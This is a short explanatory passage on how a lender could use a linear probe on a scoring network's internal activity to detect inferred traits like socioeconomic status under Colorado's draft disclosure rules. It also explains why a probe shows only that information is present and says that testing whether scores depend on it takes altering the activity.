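A lender could also use a linear probe to look for the kind of unlabelled inference that Colorado's August draft rules would have required it to disclose, such as an applicant's socioeconomic status. If the lender knew the status of some past applicants, it could test whether a weighted sum of the network's internal activity predicts that status. A good prediction would show only that the information is present. To find out whether scores depend on that information, the lender would have to alter that part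 of the activity and score the same applicants again.
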